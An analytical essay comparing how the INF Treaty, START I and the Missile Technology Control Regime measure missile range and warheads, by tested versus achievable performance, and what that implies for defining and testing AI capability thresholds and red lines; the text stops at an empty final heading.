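# Tested range and achievable range: missile agreements as models for AI capability thresholds

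## Why a limit on range or on AI capability needs a rule of measurement

International agreements on missiles often set their limits by range, the distance between the launch and impact points. In the *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (1987), the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. In the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), also dating from 1987, a group of supplier states agreed to restrict exports of missiles that can carry at least 500 kg at least 300 km. Both agreements need a way to decide how far a missile flies, because the same missile covers different distances depending on how its crew loads and aims it. Companies and governments have begun to write AI capability thresholds, which are stated levels of ability at which a rule, safeguard or ban begins to apply to an AI model. These thresholds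 raise a similar difficulty, because a model's measured ability depends on how hard its testers work to bring it out.

Drafters can choose between two rules of measurement. A tested-performance rule counts only the highest performance recorded in a test. An achievable-performance rule counts what a system could do under stated or best conditions, even if no one has demonstrated it.

The INF Treaty used flight tests to define range only for ballistic missiles. For cruise missiles, it counted the distance a missile could cover before its fuel ran out. The treaty is therefore a precedent for both kinds of rule, which appear in consecutive sentences of the same paragraph.

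### Why a missile has no single range

A ballistic missile behaves much like a thrown stone. Its rocket engine burns for a short time at the start, and the missile then follows an unpowered arc over most of its flight. Where it lands depends mainly on how fast it is moving when the engine stops, and at what angle. If one leaves out air resistance and the curve of the Earth, the range is

R = v² sin(2θ) / g

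where v is the speed when the engine stops, θ the angle above the horizontal and g the acceleration due to gravity. Speed enters as a square, so a modest gain in speed buys a good deal of distance. The speed in turn depends on weight. In the simplest case it is

v = u ln(m₀ / m₁)

where u is the speed of the exhaust gas, m₀ the mass of the whole missile at launch and m₁ the mass that remains once the propellant has burned. The payload, which is the mass a missile carries that does nothing to maintain flight (chiefly the warhead), sits in both of those masses. A lighter warhead makes the ratio larger and the missile faster.

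A hypothetical missile has an empty weight of 1,000 kg, 4,000 kg of propellant and an exhaust speed of 2 km per second. With a 1,000 kg warhead, it reaches about 2.2 km per second and, fired at the best angle of 45 degrees, lands about 490 km away. With a 500 kg warhead, it reaches about 2.6 km per second and lands about 690 km away. Engineers call this exchange of weight for distance the payload-range trade-off. With the heavier warhead and a steeper launch angle of 70 degrees, the same missile lands only about 320 km away. If a ban starts at 500 km, only one of these three flights reaches the limit. A crew can also shorten a flight by loading less propellant or shutting the engine down early, so a short test flight is weak evidence that a missile has a short range.

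A cruise missile resembles a small pilotless aircraft. The INF Treaty defined it as an unmanned, self-propelled vehicle that uses aerodynamic lift to stay up over most of its path. Its engine runs nearly all the way, so its range depends on how much fuel it carries and how quickly it burns that fuel, which varies with weight, speed and altitude. Designers often want it to fly low to make it harder for radar to detect, but this shortens its range because denser air creates more drag.

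Allies have disagreed over how to calculate a missile's range. France and the United Kingdom sold the United Arab Emirates the Black Shaheen, a version of their Storm Shadow cruise missile. According to the fact sheet *Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR)* (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2020), the sellers held that the sale complied with the MTCR because the missile's range, calculated at sea level, was under 300 km. The United States calculated the range at altitude, got more than 400 km, and considered the sale a violation. Both figures could be correct, because the two sides were calculating the range of different flights. In 2002 the regime's members changed their guidelines to standardize the calculation.

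### One agreement on possession and one on exports

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty on 8 December 1987, and it entered into force on 1 June 1988. It required the United States and the Soviet Union to eliminate their "shorter-range" missiles (500 to 1,000 km) within 18 months and their "intermediate-range" missiles (above 1,000 and up to 5,500 km) within three years, and banned both countries from possessing, producing or flight-testing such missiles afterwards. The treaty listed the existing types by name, including the American Pershing II and the Soviet SS-20, so the parties did not have to argue about the range of those missiles. Its rules for determining "range capability", the distance attributed to a missile type, applied to missiles outside the list, which came to include every new design. The treaty ended in August 2019, when the United States withdrew.

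The MTCR is a much looser arrangement and is not legally binding. Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States founded it in 1987 to slow the spread of missiles able to deliver nuclear weapons, and in 1993 they widened the aim to include chemical and biological weapons. It had 35 members in February 2023. The strictest class, Category I, covers missiles that can carry at least 500 kg at least 300 km, together with their main subsystems, and members are supposed to apply a strong presumption against exporting them. As the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation explains, the regime has no compliance procedure, and members who disagree can talk to each other or raise the matter at an annual meeting. Members can also reinterpret the guidelines for themselves, as the United States did in July 2020 when it began to treat some Category I drones with top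 speeds below 800 km per hour as part of the more permissive Category II, partly to sell more of them.

The INF Treaty banned possession, while the MTCR guides exports, and this difference affects which rule of measurement makes sense. Under a ban on possession, each party watches its rival build and test an arsenal over many years and accumulates a record of flights. An exporter has to decide before the sale, so it needs to know how far the missile might fly in the buyer's hands, perhaps with a lighter warhead than advertised. Its own past tests may be of little use for estimating that.

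### Thresholds and elicitation in AI

Most AI limits in use so far come from the companies that build the models. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, leading developers pledged to set thresholds at which severe risks, unless adequately mitigated, "would be deemed intolerable". The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a civil-society appeal to governments, cites that pledge along with the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It quotes OpenAI's rule that, for models above a critical level of ability in cyberattack, the company is to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. Because such a threshold can stop a company's main line of work, it matters a great deal how anyone establishes that a model has reached it.

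Elicitation is testers' term for bringing out what a model can do, through better prompts, tools, further training or more computing time. How much of it testers do can change a test's result. Suppose a threshold applies to any model that can find a security flaw in a certain program. One team pastes the program's code into the model, asks once where the flaw is, gets a wrong answer and records a failure. Another team gives the same model a tool for running the program and watching it crash, and allows ten attempts. If each attempt independently has a one-in-five chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 percent, so this team will very probably record a pass.

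Under a tested-performance rule, the model is below the threshold until the second team finishes its work and above it afterward, even though nobody has changed the model. Under an achievable-performance rule, it was above the threshold all along. The achievable-performance rule seems safer, but its drafters have to specify which tools, how many attempts and how much money to allow. A model that succeeds once in ten thousand tries, at great expense, is "capable" of the task in some sense, but perhaps not the sense a regulator had in mind.

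*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, would apply the second rule as strictly as possible. It requires a red line to be precise enough to test whether a system will cross it. Drafters would describe clearly acceptable and clearly unacceptable behaviour, then narrow the grey area between them by working through cases. A developer would then have to show that its system stays within the line for essentially all human inputs. The essay argues that measuring error rates on a sample of prompts is insufficient, because people find jailbreaks, the prompts that get round a model's safeguards, through deliberate and intensive search. It concedes that developers of current language models probably cannot meet this standard, and treats that as a reason to design different systems. Applying the standard to current models would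 therefore be close to banning them.

### What became of the 2026 deadline

A company can choose a rule of measurement and apply it on its own. Agreeing on a rule is harder for states, because each government has reason to test its own country's models leniently and to suspect the other side of doing the same. If two governments accept the same threshold but measure differently, each can comply by its own measurements and still be in violation by the other's. France, Britain and the United States were in roughly this position over the Black Shaheen missile.

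The organizers of the Global Call, led by the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched it on 22 September 2025 during the United Nations General Assembly. More than 200 prominent people supported it, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state. The organizers asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on international red lines that were "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". The route they proposed was more modest, since by that date they hoped for a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a joint ministerial statement launching them.

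The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* gives examples of red lines without endorsing any particular one, and the examples differ in what they would require anyone to measure. A ban on handing nuclear launch decisions to an AI system restricts what people do with AI, so a state can accept it without testing any models. The American and Chinese leaders agreed in 2024 that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons. Other examples depend on what a system can do. One would prohibit the uncontrolled release of agents "capable of disrupting critical infrastructure", and another concerns systems whose powers of persuasion "demonstrably exceed human expert levels". "Capable of" suggests a rule based on achievable performance and "demonstrably" suggests one based on tested performance, though the drafters probably did not mean to choose between them.

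In December 2025, 76 experts from 16 countries met behind closed doors in London. According to The Future Society's summary, *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*, they favoured restrictions that would take effect automatically at set levels of capability, but left those levels "yet to be defined". Some participants doubted that anyone could set the levels without being arbitrary, since AI systems already help to improve other AI systems and the progress is continuous.

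By late November 2026 governments had produced a series of appeals and declarations, but not the agreement that the campaign wanted. In September, 22 leaders and ministers, none of them from the United States or China, signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of Finland. The signatories ask UN member states to explore creating an institution that could, among other things, "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed", but the text specifies no thresholds and no method for telling when a model has crossed one. On 9 November six governments and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, signed a declaration that comes closer to addressing the problem of measurement. According to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), they committed to a common framework for evaluating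 advanced models and agreed to publish their non-sensitive findings in a standardized format so that others can compare them.

Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres was still asking states to "begin discussions" on a multilateral framework for AI risk that would include common approaches to testing, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reports that he wanted the framework within a year, so his target fell almost a year after the campaign's. On 24 November he told the Security Council that cooperation would mean agreeing on "common methods to evaluate and verify risks", in the words of Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

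In the same month, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that developers adopt common limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", and keep to them until the ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so a lower figure means a better model. Pachocki attached a number to the proposal, saying he expects further transformative abilities to appear at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7. A limit of this kind is attractive because the figure does not depend on how cleverly anyone prompts the model, but the proposal led almost immediately to a dispute over units.

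Perplexity per token depends on how a company splits text into tokens, the fragments that models read. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objected that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Each token is then easier to guess, so the perplexity per token is lower. If two models predict a given word equally well, but one reads it as a single token and the other as two, the second model's average log-perplexity per token is half the first's, and the second model looks much closer to the limit. Developers could remove this particular distortion by measuring per character of text, but they would first have to agree to do so and agree on which text to use.

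## Counting only what has been tested: the INF rule for ballistic missiles

For ground-launched ballistic missiles not listed among the existing types in Article III, Article VII(4) of the *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* defined range capability as "the maximum range to which it has been tested". If a new missile's longest test flight covered 450 km, its range under the treaty was 450 km, even if its designers were sure it could go farther. The rule did not specify a payload, propellant load or launch angle, so the country testing the missile could choose all three.

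### The list, the type rules and the test flight

The treaty covered a ballistic missile in the banned range only if it was ground-launched and designed to deliver weapons. For a new missile, test flights could determine both its purpose and its range. Under Article VII(1), a missile counted as a weapon-delivery vehicle once its owner had flight-tested or deployed it for that purpose, and a test with a simulated warhead qualified.

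Under Articles VII(1) and VII(2), a finding about one missile applied to every missile of the same type. The State Department explained in its analysis for the Senate, part of the White House's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Message* (1988), that without these "type rules" a party that suspected a violation would have had to prove its case for each missile, instead of showing only that one missile of the type had qualified. If a state built 200 missiles of a new type and flew one of them 600 km, all 200 counted as shorter-range missiles, including the 199 that had never been flown.

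That 600 km flight would itself have broken the treaty's ban on flight tests. For new ballistic missiles, the range limit was therefore in effect a limit on test flights. A state stayed within it as long as no new type's longest flight was between 500 and 5,500 km.

Article III lists eight existing missile types by name, so their coverage did not depend on their test records. One was the Soviet SS-23. Maynard Glitman, who led the American delegation in Geneva from 1985 to 1988, recalled in an oral history that the Soviets at first denied the missile existed, then admitted it did but said it could not fly 500 km and should stay out of the treaty. In the spring of 1987 a senior Soviet official, Viktor Karpov, named it among the missiles that Moscow might give up, and it went on the list. Its inclusion caused controversy in the Soviet Union. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's reference page *INF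 Treaty* records the Soviet view that the SS-23 had never flown 500 km in a test and that the United States had insisted on including it. If so, the range rule in Article VII(4) would not have covered the missile. Listing it by name let the Americans act on a suspicion about what it could do without proving it, though only because the Soviets agreed.

A rule that counts test flights also has to define a test flight, which the negotiators discovered near the end of the talks. In *The INF Treaty, Part III* (2016) from ADST, an association that collects diplomats' recollections, Glitman describes learning then about rockets that neither delegation had considered. These rockets launched satellites and test objects, fell within the banned range and could look much like the missiles due for destruction. The Americans who ran these programs seemed unaware that the talks affected them.

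Article VII(12) solved the problem with an exemption. Each side could keep up to 35 launchers for research boosters, provided that the launchers stood above ground at declared sites and that the boosters were used to test objects other than themselves and had different stages from the missiles on the list. The owner had to announce each launch at least ten days ahead. Other paragraphs exempted interceptors built only to hit objects above the Earth's surface, and sea-based missiles fired from a distinguishable test stand on land. Without these exemptions, an ordinary research launch could have caused a whole class of rockets to be banned.

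### The case for counting only flights

The Senate Foreign Relations Committee gave weight to executive-branch statements such as the State Department's analysis of the treaty. In June 1988 President Reagan objected that the committee's report ranked such statements second only to the treaty text as a guide to the treaty's meaning (Reagan Library, 1988). But the analysis restates the range rule in one line and gives no reason for it, so the reasons have to be inferred from what officials wrote about neighbouring provisions.

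A state can observe another state's missile tests by national technical means, which are its own satellites, radars and other sensors. These can detect the heat of the engine and follow the missile along its arc. The State Department gave ease of observation as the reason for the treaty's rules on counting missiles in storage, which relied on features that satellites could pick out. Long test flights are also easy to observe this way, and Article XII helped by forbidding each side to interfere with the other's sensors or to conceal things from them. To measure the distance flown, an observer needs only the launch and impact points. Two governments that track the same flight should arrive at nearly the same distance, so a dispute like the one over the Black Shaheen is unlikely.

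The rule also meant that neither side had to open its design offices to the other. Satellites can support rough estimates of the weights and exhaust speed that determine how far a missile could fly, but good figures come from blueprints and factories. Inspectors could not enter missile factories, though they permanently monitored the gates of one Soviet plant and one American plant. According to the White House message, the United States had insisted on keeping inspectors out for national security reasons.

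Glitman's account helps to explain why. The Soviets could demand every inspection right that his delegation did. A member of the National Security Council staff observed that the American proposal was at one point so broad that Soviet inspectors could have asked to enter a Kellogg's cereal factory. The delegation also had trouble finishing its proposals, because each time it closed a loophole its members thought of another. Glitman was describing the rules for verifying that missiles had been destroyed, but negotiators would probably have had the same trouble with a rule about what a missile might do under the best conditions, because they could always imagine another configuration, whereas a list of past flights is finite.

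The most important argument for the rule is that states are reluctant to rely on weapons they have never flown. The State Department used this argument to defend the ban on flight tests. It wrote that a state that secretly built forbidden missiles probably could not test them adequately without the United States noticing, and that without realistic testing the state would have less confidence that they worked. If that is right, the longest test flight is a fair guide to the range a military will plan around, and the rule loses little by ignoring untested range.

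How much it loses depends on the missile. An entirely new design can fail in many ways, and few commanders would base a war plan on one. But if a missile has flown 450 km many times with a heavy warhead, its engineers can calculate fairly well how it will perform with a lighter one. The argument also doesn't cover a missile that has flown beyond the treaty's upper range limit. Gruner, a former adviser to the American delegation, writes in *Back to the Future with INF (and SRINF)* (2014) that negotiators foresaw how Moscow might get round the ban by testing an intercontinental missile at shorter distances.

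The zero limit made the rule easier to enforce. Glitman explained that if a treaty allows 100 missiles, inspectors must make sure that the next one they see is not the 101st, so his side had looked into fixing tamper-proof tags to Soviet launchers. If the treaty allows none, a single sighting proves a violation. Similarly, under the type rules, one recorded flight in the prohibited range was enough to ban every missile of a new type.

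### Counting warheads under START I

The two governments used the same method to count the warheads on each missile in START I, the 1991 treaty that cut their long-range nuclear forces. A long-range missile can carry several re-entry vehicles, the shells that bring warheads down through the atmosphere, and outsiders cannot tell how many are under the nose cone. The treaty, in the copy hosted by the human rights group Equipo Nizkor, gave existing missile types a number from an agreed list and gave each new type the largest number of re-entry vehicles its owner had flight-tested on it.

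Under that rule alone, a state could have tested a new missile with three re-entry vehicles and later loaded it with eight. One way START I made this harder was by counting simulated releases during a flight test as well as real ones. A missile that released three re-entry vehicles and simulated the release of five more counted as carrying eight.

The other safeguard in START I was a minimum warhead count based on throw-weight, which is roughly the weight a missile can send toward its targets. The minimum for a new missile was 40 percent of its throw-weight divided by the weight of the lightest re-entry vehicle tested on that type, rounded down. For example, if a new missile has a throw-weight of 2,000 kg and its lightest tested re-entry vehicle weighs 150 kg, the calculation is 800 divided by 150, or about 5.3. The missile therefore counts as carrying at least five warheads, even if no test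 has involved more than three.

This minimum adds an element of achievable performance to a rule otherwise based on tested performance. It applied to new missiles with a single re-entry vehicle and to those with a multiple-warhead front section of an existing design. If the front section was fundamentally new, the parties had to negotiate whether the minimum applied, and only the tests counted until they agreed. Each side could have no more than two such types.

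START I also gave observers better evidence about each flight. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence noted that the treaty required the two sides to exchange unencrypted telemetry, the data that a missile radios back in flight, from all tests of intercontinental and submarine-launched missiles. Telemetry can reveal events that radar may miss, such as a rehearsed release. The 1991 treaty therefore still based its counting on test flights, but it limited each side's choice of tests and gave the other side access to the flight data.

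### A recorded score as an AI threshold

Applied to AI, a tested-performance rule would say that a model crosses a threshold when any recorded evaluation of it reaches a set score on a named test, and that the finding covers every copy of the model. If the recorded scores are s₁, s₂, …, sₙ, the model's capability under the rule is

C = max(s₁, s₂, …, sₙ)

and the model is over the threshold when C is at least S, the score that the rule sets. Further tests can raise C but never lower it, so a developer cannot cancel an alarming result by running a weaker test afterward.

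The type rule is easy to apply to AI models. Copies of a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, are identical, while missiles from one production line vary slightly, so a result for one copy is good evidence about the rest. It is harder to decide what counts as the same model. Developers often release versions with further training, and one of these may be better at the dangerous task than the version that was tested.

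The INF Treaty dealt with a similar uncertainty by counting certain missile canisters as complete missiles unless the owner proved to the other side's satisfaction that they contained no missile. An AI rule could likewise treat any model derived from one above the threshold as also above it until the developer shows otherwise.

Such a rule would have advantages. Developers would know in advance which result triggers their obligations. An auditor could check the record and, if the developer had kept the model and the test materials, rerun the evaluation, which nobody can do with a missile flight. The regulator would not need to know how the developer trained the model, and nobody would have to settle what the model might do with better tools or a more determined user, which experts might never agree on.

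An AI model's test score can be partly luck, which has no real parallel in missile testing. If a missile lands 600 km away, it can fly 600 km. Suppose a model answers half of all questions of a certain kind correctly, and the threshold is 60 correct answers on a test of 100 such questions. The model has about a 3 percent chance of reaching 60 on any one run. If the developer runs the test 20 times with fresh questions, the chance that at least one run reaches 60 rises to about 44 percent. A rule that counts the highest score would therefore penalize the developers who test most. Drafters could avoid this by requiring a longer test or a second run to confirm the result. The problem disappears where a single success proves the ability, as when a model produces a working attack on a piece of software and the testers can run it.

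A larger problem is that the rule has no effect if nobody tests. With no recorded scores there is no C, and the model passes by default. This gap was tolerable in the INF Treaty because armies had their own reasons to test their missiles, and their rivals could observe the flights. Neither condition holds for AI. A company can sell a model for writing software without ever checking whether it could help someone make a biological weapon, and its customers would not notice the omission. If a bad result might oblige the company to stop work, it has a reason not to test. When it does run an evaluation, satellites cannot observe it because it takes place on computers.

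A threshold based on recorded results therefore needs a rule requiring developers to test their models. The rule would have to specify which evaluations they must run and when, for instance before release and again after substantial further training. It would also have to require complete records, including failed and abandoned runs, and give an outside tester access to the model. The simplest way to enforce the rule is to count any model without the required results as over the threshold, which would give developers a reason to test.

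Even so, a developer could meet the duty with a weak test, much as a state could fly a missile with few re-entry vehicles. A minimum like the one in START I might help. For example, a regulator could presume that a model trained with more computing power than one already over the threshold is over it too, unless thorough testing indicates otherwise. This presumption would be cruder than its missile equivalent, because throw-weight physically limits how many warheads of a given weight a missile can carry, while computing power is only a loose guide to whether a model has any particular skill.

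## Counting what a design can achieve: the INF rule for cruise missiles and the MTCR

Article VII(4) of the *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* defined the range capability of a new ground-launched cruise missile as the greatest distance it could cover "in its standard design mode flying until fuel exhaustion", regardless of how far it had flown in tests. A state could therefore break the treaty with a missile it had never tested beyond 100 km, if the missile carried enough fuel to fly 600 km.

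### The distance to an empty tank

Because the treaty measured a cruise missile's range "until fuel exhaustion", its owner could not lower the counted range by ending every test flight early, as the owner of a ballistic missile could. The owner of a cruise missile also could not argue for a shorter range on the grounds that crews in wartime would want the missile to arrive with fuel to spare.

The treaty measured the distance by projecting the flight path onto the Earth's surface, from launch to impact. Turns therefore add to the distance, but climbing and diving do not. On the natural reading, a missile that flies 200 km out and 200 km back has covered 400 km, even though it lands where it started.

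Article II, which defines the treaty's terms, does not explain "standard design mode". The phrase presumably means the speed, altitude and load for which the designers built the missile, which would exclude modifications such as replacing the warhead with fuel. That reading is less helpful for a missile that can fly either high or low. Suppose a missile carries 400 kg of fuel and burns 1 kg per kilometre near the ground but only 0.65 kg at altitude. Flying low all the way, it covers 400 km and is outside the ban. Flying high all the way, it covers about 615 km and is inside. If it burns half its fuel at altitude and then descends to avoid radar, it covers about 508 km and is just inside. The missile is the same in all three cases, and its owner knows far better than a rival which profile is the standard one.

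The INF rule's wording came from the *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, the 1979 agreement known as SALT II, which never entered into force. SALT II counted a bomber as a heavy bomber if it was equipped for cruise missiles "capable of a range in excess of 600 kilometers". Law Insider's *Second Agreed Statement Sample Clauses* reproduces the two governments' definition of "capable". Like the INF rule, it uses the maximum distance a missile can fly in its standard design mode until its fuel runs out, measured by projecting the flight path onto the Earth's surface.

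The INF Treaty doesn't explain why it treats ballistic and cruise missiles differently, but the reason is probably that test flights reveal much less about a cruise missile. Its engine gives off less heat than a rocket's, and it may fly low and change direction many times. A tester can fly it in a circuit and end the flight with half its fuel unused. Outsiders cannot reliably work out its range from its shape, the vehicle that carries it or the tests they observe. A rule based on the longest recorded flight would have rewarded the side that was better at hiding its flights or keeping them short. The rule the negotiators chose avoided that, but proving a violation required an estimate of how much fuel the missile carried and how quickly it burned it. This became a serious difficulty when the United States accused Russia of violating the treaty with its 9M729 missile.

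### How the MTCR defines range and payload

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) applies an achievable-performance rule to rockets as well as cruise missiles, and spells it out in more detail. Its list of controlled goods is the *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024), dated 14 March 2024, which appears to be the current edition. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) records that the 2024 update changed only a technical note on iron alloys. The European Union still used the March 2024 text when it revised its own control list, according to the *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025). A British notice of November 2026, reposted as Mr. Sanctions' *Notice to Exporters 2026/24* (2026), is weaker evidence that the annex is still current, because it attributes recent changes to other export-control regimes and does not mention the MTCR.

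Item 1.A of the Annex places in Category I complete rocket systems (including space launchers and research rockets) and complete unmanned aircraft (including cruise missiles and reconnaissance drones) that are "capable of delivering" a payload of at least 500 kg to a range of at least 300 km. The Annex defines each of these terms.

Range is the maximum distance the system can travel in stable flight, measured along the Earth's surface. Four technical notes cover how to calculate it. Under the first, the calculation is based on the design and assumes full tanks, so a seller cannot escape the limit by instructing the buyer to fill the missile only partway. Under the second, operational restrictions and limits imposed by telemetry or data links do not count. A drone with fuel for 800 km has a range of 800 km even if its radio link reaches only 200 km from the ground station, since the buyer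 might fit a better radio or program the route in advance.

Under the third note, a rocket's range is the distance it covers on the trajectory that takes it farthest, assuming still air and the ICAO standard atmosphere, civil aviation's reference table of pressure and temperature by altitude. Under the fourth, an unmanned aircraft's range is the one-way distance it can fly in the same standard atmosphere at its most fuel-efficient speed and altitude. A reconnaissance drone that normally flies 200 km out and then returns therefore has a range of at least 400 km.

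The fourth note also answers the question that divided the United States from France and Britain over the Black Shaheen, because it clearly rules out calculating range at sea level. For the example missile with 400 kg of fuel, an MTCR official would record a range of 615 km, whatever the designers considered its standard mode. The MTCR rule is therefore stricter than the INF rule for cruise missiles. It also leaves less to argue about, because engineers can calculate what is "most fuel-efficient", while what is "standard" depends partly on the owner's intentions.

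A cruise missile's payload includes the warhead, fuzes, decoys, jammers, the brackets that hold the munitions, and equipment that alters the missile's radar signature. Several of these count only if they can be removed without weakening the missile's structure. A missile with a 430 kg warhead and 80 kg of removable brackets and jammers therefore has a payload of 510 kg, which exceeds the 500 kg threshold.

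The Annex also explains that goods are "capable of" serving a purpose if they are suitable for it, even if nobody configured, modified or specified them for it. Its example is a memory circuit built to military specifications, which is "capable of" operating in a missile's guidance system even if its maker intended another use. Two narrower terms appear elsewhere in the list. "Designed or modified" goods have properties that fit them for an application, though they may have other uses. "Specially designed" goods have, in the Annex's missile example, no other function or use. For complete missiles, the Annex uses "capable of", the broadest of the three terms, so a space agency cannot take its rocket out of Category I by pointing out that it built the rocket to launch satellites.

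Finally, the introduction to the Annex instructs governments reviewing an export to "take account of the ability to trade off" range and payload. Besides checking the stated range and payload, the reviewer has to ask how far the missile would go with 500 kg aboard, even if the manufacturer has never offered that version.

### A missile advertised at 237 km

A simplified rocket shows how much this instruction matters. It carries 3,800 kg of propellant in a structure weighing 1,100 kg, and its exhaust gas leaves at 2,250 m per second. Gravity and air resistance cost it 800 m per second of speed on the way up. If P is the payload in kilograms, the speed when the engine stops is

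v = 2,250 × ln((4,900 + P) / (1,100 + P)) − 800

and the range at the best launch angle is v²/g, with g at 9.81 m per second squared.

| Payload | Speed when the engine stops | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 kg | 1,524 m/s | 237 km |
| 500 kg | 1,937 m/s | 382 km |
| 250 kg | 2,213 m/s | 499 km |

The manufacturer accurately advertises a missile as carrying a 1,000 kg warhead 237 km. If the missile has flown only with that warhead, its range under a tested-performance rule is also 237 km. But the MTCR places it in Category I, because it could carry 500 kg for 382 km. It could carry any payload up to about 745 kg at least 300 km.

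To take the missile out of Category I, the manufacturer would have to change the design, for example by fitting smaller tanks. With the same structure and tanks that held less than about 3,290 kg of propellant, the rocket could no longer carry 500 kg for 300 km. Filling the existing tanks only to that level would not change the missile's category, because the first technical note assumes full tanks. Even with smaller tanks, the missile would fly about 400 km with a 250 kg payload. It would therefore fall under Item 19, the part of the more permissive Category II that covers complete systems with a maximum range of 300 km or more but too little lifting power for Item 1. An undated handbook chapter on that item, *Other Rocket and UAV Systems*, explains that such missiles are controlled because chemical and biological weapons have no minimum weight comparable to the one that critical mass sets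 for nuclear weapons.

The calculation treats the Earth as flat, which takes about 20 km off the longest of the three flights. It ignores the distance the rocket covers while its engine is running and air resistance on the way down. It also holds the losses at 800 m per second for every payload, although a lighter missile accelerates faster and so loses less to gravity and more to the air. Finally, it assumes that the missile still flies properly with a light nose, but a real missile may become unstable when its centre of gravity moves back, or may overheat or break up at the higher speed. Some of these corrections would raise the figures and others would lower them, but halving the warhead would still add well over 100 km.

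Iraq did this in the 1980s. Its Soviet-supplied Scud missiles carried a warhead of about a tonne for roughly 280 km, not far enough to reach Tehran from Iraqi territory. Iraqi engineers cut the warhead to half its weight or less and lengthened the body, partly with sections cut from other Scuds, to hold about a tonne more propellant. The modified missile, the Al-Hussein, flew about 600 km. Iraq fired it at Tehran in 1988 and at Israel and Saudi Arabia in 1991. Many of the missiles broke up on the way down but were still dangerous.

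In the simplified rocket, halving the payload from 1,000 kg to 500 kg raises the range by about 60 percent. Adding another tonne of propellant, in tanks weighing an extra 100 kg, then takes the 500 kg payload about 501 km, a little more than double the advertised range. The Iraqi case therefore supports the trade-off instruction but also goes beyond it. The Annex's definition of range covers what a buyer can do with the missile as supplied, by choosing a lighter load and the best trajectory, but not modifications such as enlarging the propellant tanks.

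The MTCR deals with that second possibility through promises. Its guidelines, reprinted in the MTCR *Annex Handbook* (2017), require a supplier to obtain assurances from the buyer's government before approving the transfer of any listed item that could contribute to a delivery system for weapons of mass destruction. The buyer must promise not to modify, copy or pass on the item without the supplier's consent. A government at war may break such a promise, so this safeguard depends on how well the supplier judges the buyer.

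### The case for counting what nobody has shown

The danger from an exported missile depends on what the buyer can do with it, but its advertised range is a marketing choice. Even an accurate brochure describes a configuration that the seller thinks customers want, and a buyer who wants to hit a more distant city can alter that configuration. The handbook chapter on Item 19 warns that a missile's inherent capability "may differ significantly" from the manufacturer's specifications or the way its makers intend it to operate.

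The MTCR rule also removes the incentive to avoid testing a missile's full capability. Under a rule based on tested performance, a country that wants to export a missile benefits from keeping its test flights short and its warheads heavy. This gains it nothing under the MTCR, because officials work out the range from the design, starting with the fuel tanks. They can also decide before the first flight, which matters because manufacturers sign export contracts for weapons still in development, and a buyer may already own a new missile by the time it has a convincing test record.

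Fairness is another argument against a tested-performance rule. Two manufacturers with nearly identical missiles should get the same licensing decision. If one of them had tested its missile with a light warhead for innocent reasons, the rule would penalize it for learning more about its own product.

A rule based on achievable performance works best when the people who apply it can see the design, because they have to calculate what the missile could do. An exporting government can usually make this calculation, since it can require its own manufacturer to hand over drawings, engine data and fuel consumption figures before it grants a licence. Governments watching a rival's arsenal have no such power, so the same wording is much easier to apply in the MTCR than it was in the INF Treaty.

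### How much rests on engineering judgement

Even with good data, analysts have to make choices. Suppose a second analyst estimates the exhaust speed of the simplified rocket, with 500 kg aboard, 5 percent lower, at about 2,140 m per second. She also thinks the losses during the climb are nearer 1,000 m per second than 800. Both changes are plausible, but her estimate of the range is 261 km, against the first analyst's 382 km, and the missile is no longer in Category I. An analyst finds the missile's speed by subtracting one uncertain number from another, then squares it to calculate the range, which magnifies the error. Small disagreements about the engine therefore become large disagreements about distance. UN experts faced a version of this problem in 2003 with Iraq's Al-Samoud 2.

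Drones are harder still, as the handbook chapter acknowledges. One reason is that a drone can trade payload for fuel as well as for range. A large drone might weigh 2,300 kg empty, hold 1,500 kg of fuel and have a maximum takeoff weight of 4,000 kg. With full tanks, it could carry only 200 kg of payload. Someone who read only the note about full tanks might conclude that the drone can't carry 500 kg. But an operator who leaves out 300 kg of fuel can load 500 kg and still have 1,200 kg of fuel, enough for far more than 300 km. Applying the instruction on trade-offs gives the sensible answer, that the drone is in Category I, though a manufacturer's lawyer could still cite the note to argue otherwise.

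No one has the authority to settle such arguments for the whole group. The regime has no secretariat, and its members take all decisions by consensus. The *Annex Handbook*, a United States government document with no official standing in the regime, explains that the partners do not decide on licences together. Each government applies the guidelines under its own law, and the guidelines leave the decision on a transfer to the exporting government's "sole and sovereign judgement". Without a common judge, a rule based on achievable performance can therefore become 35 national rules, each applied by a government that relies on its own engineers and has its own arms industry to consider.

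The guidelines have a second test that does not depend on range. If a government judges from the available information that a buyer intends to use any missile to deliver weapons of mass destruction, it should presume against the sale, whether or not the missile appears in the Annex. This test covers some cases that a range calculation would miss, but it requires a judgement about the buyer's intentions, which is usually easier to dispute than a judgement about engines.

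### The American exception for slow drones

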